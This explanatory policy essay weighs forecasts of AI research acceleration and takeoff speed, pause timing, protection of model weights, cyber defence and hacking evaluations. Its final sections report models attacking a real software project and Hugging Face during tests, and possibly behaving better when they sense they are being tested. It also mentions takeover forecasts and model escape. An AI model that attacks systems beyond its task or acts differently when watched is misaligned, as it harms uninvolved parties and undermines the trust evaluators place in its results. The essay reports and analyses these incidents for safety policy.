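OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best public data on how much AI already helps with research. In October 2026, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI therefore still seems well short of automating all its coding, which is where takeoff begins.

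Agents that often fail can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch.

| Agent's success rate | Average time the person spends | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 53 minutes | 3.4 times |
| 46% | 1 hour 52 minutes | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 2 hours 30 minutes | 1.2 times |

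Someone who had equal numbers of tasks in the first and last rows would work about 1.8 times as fast. If agents then did all the tasks in the first row perfectly and nobody had to check the work, that person would still be only 2.4 times as fast. The tasks AI does worst limit the overall speed, which is one reason takeoff might be slower than the most impressive results suggest.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The finding applies to well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

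The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares two estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. Benchmark trends suggested that by September the best models could do tasks that take a person about 27 hours, while OpenAI's data on its own research implied about 12 minutes. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, and success is often harder to define. Critics replied that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic might be far ahead.

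Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because agents that fail half the time can still make a company much faster. The AI Futures Project had already found problems with task length, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that nobody knows what length would correspond to automating all coding. The group now prefers to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and how quickly that gain is growing. For example, if AI made programmers three times as fast, the gain would be twice their unaided speed. If that gain doubled every six months, after two years they would be 33 times as fast as without AI.

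### How the estimate changes the advice on pausing

Suppose a government needs nine months to pass and enforce a rule once it sees that takeoff has begun. If takeoff lasts five years, the government can wait for clear evidence. If takeoff lasts 18 months, the rule takes effect halfway through, though in Gan's model AI would still have made less than a fifth of the takeoff's total progress. If takeoff lasts six months, the rule takes effect three months after takeoff ends. Someone who expects a short takeoff should therefore want the rule ready, and perhaps in force, before takeoff begins.

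Members of the AI Futures Project agree that governments should pace AI development aggressively by the time AI automates coding. They disagree about whether to start sooner, partly because their median dates for automated coding differ, ranging from 2027 to 2030 in August. Starting sooner delays the beginning of takeoff more than it lengthens takeoff itself, so it is worthwhile for someone who thinks AI will be dangerous before it automates coding, but less so for someone who thinks most of the danger comes later.

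An estimate of takeoff speed also helps a regulator choose a trigger for action. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose acting when a model has sped up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for at least three months. They chose this figure because it fits the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies.

In a fast takeoff, such a trigger could come dangerously late. In Gan's version of the 18-month example, progress reaches five times its starting speed after about 13 months. A regulator who waited for three months of progress at that speed would act at about month 16, with less than two months left. If progress were already twice as fast as the old trend when takeoff began, the trigger would come at about month 12.

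The right limit on monthly risk also depends on how long takeoff lasts. The illustrative limit of 1 percent a month for each of three companies would allow a total risk of about 17 percent over a six-month takeoff, but 84 percent over five years. A limit that seems tolerable if takeoff is short would be disastrous if takeoff turned out to be long and nobody lowered the limit.

Paul Christiano is an example of how the same forecast can go with different advice. He once wrote a well-known argument that takeoff would be slow. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress and thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

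### Weak forecasts and the incentive to race

Takeoff forecasts have a weak empirical basis. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, trusts it less for takeoff speed than for the date when takeoff begins, and expected little new evidence about takeoff speed during 2026. He told Lawfare that automating AI research would make it faster, but that nobody knows by how much.

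The group has made large mistakes before. An earlier version of its model did not properly account for research getting harder and contained a bug. Fixing these and other problems moved its forecast for automated coding three to five years later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario. By July, newer data suggested 75 percent. That is a fairly good record for such a specific forecast, but it tests the forecast only for the years before takeoff.

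Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved a great deal in one year:

| When he made the forecast | What he expected |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI automates coding by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI automates coding by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A 50 percent chance before 2029 that AI replaces the best human AI researchers |
| November 2026 | AI probably replaces them in 2027 |

Some of this movement was a response to new data, as it should be. But in April Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute the November change to METR's findings about Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

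Outsiders can't fully check those findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even existing models are hard to assess. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

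An uncertain estimate can still be useful if every plausible answer leads to the same decision. If takeoff could last from six months to five years, a government that needs nine months to respond should prepare now. Narrowing the range to between one and two years wouldn't change that. But the original range would be a very poor basis for choosing which month to start a pause.

The other objection is that forecasts of a fast takeoff may encourage racing. A country with a six-month lead would finish a six-month takeoff before its rival had started, but the same lead would be worth much less in a ten-year takeoff because the rival would never be far behind. More accurate information normally helps a single person who reasons well, but it can hurt rivals by giving each a stronger reason to go first.

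So far, many people have responded to evidence of faster progress by asking for caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its data in September. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown in their November forecast, but they did not present the result as a reason to hurry. Governments and investors might react differently, and they are less likely to explain their reasons in public.

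Publishing the evidence behind an estimate could also help competitors. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The company has a commercial interest in such secrecy, but the worry is reasonable, because any company trying to catch up could follow a detailed account of which tasks AI had automated and how.

Independent measurement of how much AI is speeding up research is useful on every view if evaluators publish the overall result and give governments the details confidentially. It would provide warning in a short takeoff and help governments avoid pausing too early in a long one. After a pause, it would help them decide how slowly companies should restart. Forecasts of a particular date or takeoff length are harder to defend as useful on every view, because a confident but wrong forecast could waste a pause, and a believable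 forecast of a fast takeoff could start a race.

### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can use the model without paying to train it. According to IFP, well-resourced governments can already do this. If a company trained a model that could fully automate AI research, a rival would want its weights more than almost anything else, because the model could help build its successors.

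Better protection of model weights helps someone who wants to win a race, because the leader keeps its advantage. It also helps someone who wants a pause, because a country outside an agreement could use stolen weights to catch up with the countries that had stopped, and a country inside it could run them in secret. Gan estimates that halving the rate of copying would give a pausing leader almost 15 months instead of 12. That estimate covers only part of the benefit, since a stolen model can also speed up the thief's own research.

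The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could widen America's lead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that American companies would reach superhuman AI in 12 months at full speed, and that a rival would need 24 months without theft. If the rival can steal the weights, it gets there a month after the Americans, which cuts their lead from 12 months to one.

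| American policy | Americans arrive | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, and the rival steals the weights | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Six months slower, with security ready in time | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Six months slower, and the rival steals the weights anyway | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Full speed, with security ready in time | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

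The slowdown widens the lead only if it gives the companies time to finish their security work. If they could have finished it at full speed, slowing down gives up half the lead gained through security, though the extra time might still be worth having for other reasons. The example also leaves out that the rival would have weaker American models to copy during the slowdown.

Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers to distill it. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could extend the US lead by about seven months. That figure may be too high, since the companies behind such estimates would benefit from tighter controls on their competitors.

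IFP wants the government to run a trial of data centres built to Security Level 4 or 5, standards meant to protect model weights even from foreign governments. It cites estimates by the research organisation RAND that a small trial would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Such a facility would also be a safer place to test a new model, because it would be harder for the model to escape.

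Security has some drawbacks on every view. A company might cite it as a reason to keep out independent evaluators, and measures that keep spies out of data centres may also keep out inspectors. Security standards that slow down only careful companies would help reckless ones. Strong security also makes winning a race more valuable, because rivals are less able to steal what the winner builds. A government that expected its models to leak might see less point in racing and be more willing to negotiate.

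That last effect is the best reason to doubt that security helps on every view, but it is probably smaller than the benefit. If anybody can steal the strongest model, no government can enforce a pause, and a leader whose advantage is secure can give up some of it to be more cautious. Protecting weights is therefore useful on every view, provided that evaluators and inspectors keep their access. The work has to begin early because a company can't rebuild its data centres during a takeoff that lasts a few months.

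### Defending society against AI-assisted attacks

The second kind of security work protects everyone else. Software contains many undiscovered flaws that AI can find quickly. If defenders use a new model before attackers can, they have a chance to fix the worst flaws first. IFP thinks cybersecurity may favour defenders, while biology is likely to favour attackers, because people can send out a software update much faster than they can make and distribute a vaccine.

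Defenders have months to prepare before attackers can download models that match today's frontier in hacking ability. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese models and open-weight models trailed the frontier by about eight months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in hacking ability slightly lower. IFP reports that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. The last two figures imply that the best closed models are about two and a half times as capable at hacking as the best models attackers can download.

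Defensive work would be useful with or without a pause. During a pause, open-weight models would gradually catch up with the frozen frontier, and defenders would no longer have better tools than attackers. But attackers would then stop getting stronger models, and each fixed flaw would stay fixed. Without a pause, defenders would keep their advantage but would have to repeat the work with each new generation of models. If companies raced ahead after a pause ended, the work already done would leave defenders fewer flaws to fix in a hurry.

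IFP recommends a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, with free AI tools for people who run critical infrastructure. It also proposes using AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents some common flaws, with the goal of securing the most important software by 2030. If takeoff begins in 2027, most of the translation could come too late, so someone who expects a short takeoff should start with the software that would do the most damage if it failed.

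Work by Anthropic shows how useful it can be to find security weaknesses early. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher and an unreleased model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that experts had studied for two years. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real systems, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

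The same research could have been dangerous if millions of people had depended on HAWK. Attackers and defenders can both use a method for finding flaws, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. Finding a flaw helps only if someone can repair it before others exploit it. IFP's proposals address this partly by funding repairs as well as searches.

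Stronger defences won't stop an AI that can achieve its goals without hacking, and they may not hold against superintelligence. But they would make it harder for a weaker system to steal money, take over computers or copy itself onto them. IFP adds that stronger defences could raise the level of capability at which a slowdown becomes necessary. Fixing flaws and hardening important systems are useful on every view, but building better tools for finding flaws qualifies only if defenders get enough of a head start.

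### Testing models' ability to hack

The third kind of security work measures how dangerous a model is. Anterola and colleagues show how the results could feed into an estimate of harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

The researchers compare the total with and without AI to estimate the extra harm a model might cause. They then adjust this estimate for how the company releases the model, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

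Hacking tests mainly help to estimate *P*. One of the best available tests simulates a company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. If every step had to succeed and the model had only one chance at each, a model that succeeded at 90 percent of steps would finish about 3 percent of its attacks. At 95 percent it would finish 19 percent, and at 99 percent it would finish 72 percent. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a model much more dangerous, and somebody who tested only individual steps might miss this.

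A test is much less useful if the result doesn't oblige anybody to act. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had set thresholds for dangerous hacking ability, though in different terms. Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. It kept testing its models but no longer had a written commitment to add safeguards if they crossed a particular threshold.

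Tests can also show that a safeguard achieves less than people hoped. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained. General skill at writing and understanding code probably explains much of the remaining improvement. Moonshot later released the weights, so other people could train the missing knowledge back in.

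That result is useful to a regulator deciding whether to rely on filtered training data. It might also interest a developer who wants a model that is better at hacking, since hacking tests can become training targets like other benchmarks. Developers who build realistic practice networks and reward a model for breaking into them could create the skill they meant to measure. Testing a finished model carries much less of this risk than repeatedly training one on similar tasks, especially if the testers keep the details private.

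The most immediate problem is that tests can cause real attacks. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards to measure its full ability. OpenAI's agents were also doing a graded task when they attacked Hugging Face. An estimate of the value of such tests will be too high if it leaves out the incidents they cause.

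The institute then replayed the situation and told the model that its target was real and belonged to someone uninvolved. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often identified attacking as harmful when asked separately. Newer models attacked less often, but they also more often mentioned being tested. They may have become safer, or they may only behave better when a situation looks like a test. If the second explanation is right, a good test result could lead a company to release a model that it should have kept back.

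Tests of a model's hacking ability are useful both to people who want to pause and to people who want to continue, since both need to know what a model can do, but only under fairly strict conditions. Testers should work on networks with no outside connection, keep detailed methods away from people training new models, and agree beforehand on what the company must do if a result is dangerous. A test with an open internet connection doesn't qualify, because it can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Training a model to hack better in order to study it doesn't qualify either, because the model may keep the skill after the study ends.
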